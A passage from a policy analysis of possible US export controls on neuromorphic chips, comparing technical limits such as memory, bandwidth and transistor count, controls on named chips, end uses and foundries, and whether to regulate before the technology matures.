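| Synaptic operations per second | 1.8 billion | 330 billion | up to 670 billion | up to 17 billion (phone) |
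| On-chip memory | 20 MB | 25 MB | over 50 MB | about 100 MB (gaming processor) |
| Total memory bandwidth | about 0.2 TB/s | 14 TB/s | about 30 TB/s | about 10 TB/s (desktop processor) |
| Transistors | about 1 billion | 2.3 billion | 80 billion | about 20 billion (phone) |

**Synaptic operations per second** would be the most direct measure of how fast a chip can run a spiking network. Going by the table, a limit of 100 billion per second would cover Loihi 2 and exclude phones. But the phone's figure assumes that it fetches every weight from main memory, at five bytes each. The phone's neural processor can do trillions of MACs per second on data it already holds.

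BIS would have to decide whether those MACs count. If they don't count, a designer could escape the limit by adding a multiplier to each core, as Intel did in Loihi 2. If they do, the limit would cover phones. A limit low enough to cover SpiNNaker2 would even cover some hearing aids. Phonak advertises one with a chip that does 7.7 billion operations, or about 3.9 billion MACs, per second.

The measure also has the same problem BIS had with "operations" in 2022. SpiNNaker2 delivers spikes in software, so its speed depends on the program and how the network is connected. Nobody appears to have proposed this limit for export controls. Gupta and Reddie come closest, because they want BIS to set limits for particular kinds of AI program instead of relying on a chip's overall speed.

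**On-chip memory** would be easier to check, since manufacturers usually publish it. But a limit that covered Loihi 2 would also cover gaming PCs and most servers. The Intel server processor that Jouppi and colleagues compared with the first TPU had 51 megabytes of on-chip memory. A limit of a gigabyte would exempt nearly all consumer products and still cover the WSE-2, but it wouldn't cover any neuromorphic chip described here. Hearing aids and small sensors have too little memory to be affected by either limit. Designers could get around such a limit by moving the weights into ordinary DRAM. Gupta and Reddie use the WSE-2's memory as evidence of a gap but don't propose a limit on capacity.

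A limit on **total memory bandwidth** would extend the DRAM limit in the January 2026 licensing rule to memory on the chip. If set at the rule's level of 6.5 terabytes per second, it would cover Loihi 2. It would also cover a 16-core desktop processor if each core could read 128 bytes per cycle at 5 gigahertz, for a total of about 10 terabytes per second. SpiNNaker2 would fall well below the limit because its small processors read only four bytes at a time. If Loihi 2 were split into three smaller chips, each would also be below the limit. Gupta and Reddie recommend that BIS justify its limits with the roofline model, which takes bandwidth into account, but they don't suggest a figure.

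**Transistor count** is an even worse measure of what a chip can do. Lowering the 30-billion limit in the foundry rules to about 2 billion would cover Loihi 2, but also the chips in practically every modern phone and many televisions. A designer could again stay under the limit by splitting the chip. Earlier guidance told foundries to investigate designs that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors, and CSET has proposed an additional warning sign for powerful processors without HBM. However, CSET was concerned about server processors, and neuromorphic chips are far smaller.

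Limits per square millimetre would make it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a chip, but they would also cover small consumer chips with plenty of cache.

### Rules for named chips, uses and factories

BIS could avoid these problems by naming the chips it wants to control. The list would be short, because few neuromorphic designs are powerful enough to matter, whereas CSET had to check more than 900 AI chip products against the existing limits. Phones and hearing aids would stay unrestricted. But a manufacturer could sell a slightly different chip under a new name, as NVIDIA did with the A800. Officials could respond with orders to individual companies, which is how they stopped unlicensed sales of the H20. Neither method would do much about a chip designed and made in China. No one seems to have publicly proposed such a list of neuromorphic chips.

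End-use controls would depend on what the buyer plans to build, not on the chip's specifications. BIS already controls supplies for supercomputers and large data centres this way. It could, for example, require a licence for chips of any speed if the exporter knows they are for a machine that can hold more than a trillion synapses. Hala Point, the largest Loihi machine, holds at most 128 billion, so it would be exempt, as would sensors and hearing aids.

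A buyer could still lie or divide its order among several companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security says China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military has made purely civilian purchases much harder to identify. An order for 570,000 chips would be hard to hide, but a smaller learner would need fewer. The memory in Byrnes's first estimate for the brain would fit on about 920 SpiNNaker2 chips, which a robotics company might plausibly buy.

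Controls on fabrication could reach chips before anyone sells them. BIS could extend the foundry rules to the 22-nanometre process used for SpiNNaker2 and Darwin3. Factories use processes of this class for car electronics, Wi-Fi chips, camera processors and hearing aids, so they would have to screen a huge number of harmless designs. The rule would have some effect on Darwin3, because its manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, is headquartered in the United States. Darwin3's designers could adapt the chip for a Chinese factory, but redoing much of the layout might take them a year or so.

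Stopping that would require tighter controls on the equipment in China's older factories. BIS has said that its 2022 rule was meant to control "key gateway items" that China could not make itself, without affecting the older kinds of chip made there. Chips made on a 22-nanometre process don't fit that description. In 2023, Gupta and Reddie also thought China could make specialised AI chips without Taiwan's factories, but they doubted that China's investments would pay off within a decade. The training of SpikingBrain on Chinese GPUs in 2025 already makes that forecast look too cautious.

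Rager and Webster, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe a technology that could be made without chip factories. Researchers can place a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface, where the wires connect at random to form a network. Their crossing points change resistance with use, a little like synapses. If people could one day buy kits for making such networks, governments would find them very hard to monitor. That prospect is distant, because Rager and Webster know of no algorithm that can train a network by changing only its wiring and connection strengths, and today's wire networks have mostly short-term memory.

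### Whether to act early

The first argument for waiting is that neuromorphic chips are few and can do little, so controls would mainly affect researchers. Intel's research community has more than 200 members worldwide, including universities and companies, and they would have to work out whether they needed a licence to share a board. One commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that smaller companies might avoid legal exports because they couldn't understand the regulations. CSET warned that Chinese companies that fear losing access to American processors may switch to domestic ones early. China already has a neuromorphic chip of its own, Darwin3.

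Regulators writing an early rule would also have to guess what the successful algorithm needs. BIS could base a limit on spikes, for example, but an algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects might not use them.

The main reply is that no government can recall chips once they are sold. BIS used a similar argument to defend the speed of its 2022 rule, saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. For neuromorphic chips, the strength of this argument depends on how many are sold. A few thousand more Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2 chips abroad would add less memory than a single server full of H100s. Several hundred thousand would be a greater concern, especially with software that could use external DRAM. The millions of GPUs already sold are a much larger stock that nobody can recall, and the first brain-like learner would probably run on those.

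Rager and Webster also favour acting before the technology matures, but they call for funding for safety research on neuromorphic hardware, not export rules. Such research wouldn't slow the field, and it would remain useful if the chips spread anyway.

Governments could also prepare a rule without adopting it. Gupta and Reddie want BIS to update its limits every two years and reconsider its measures every five, with a permanent committee of technical experts to advise on licences. Google built and deployed its first TPU in less than two years, so a fixed schedule could miss a fast project. The committee could instead watch for events such as a sparse learner matching ordinary networks on a difficult task, or a single order for more than 100,000 neuromorphic chips. BIS can issue a rule without first publishing a proposal, as it did in October 2022. If engineers had already tested the rule's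 definitions on real chips, BIS might also avoid taking another year to correct them.
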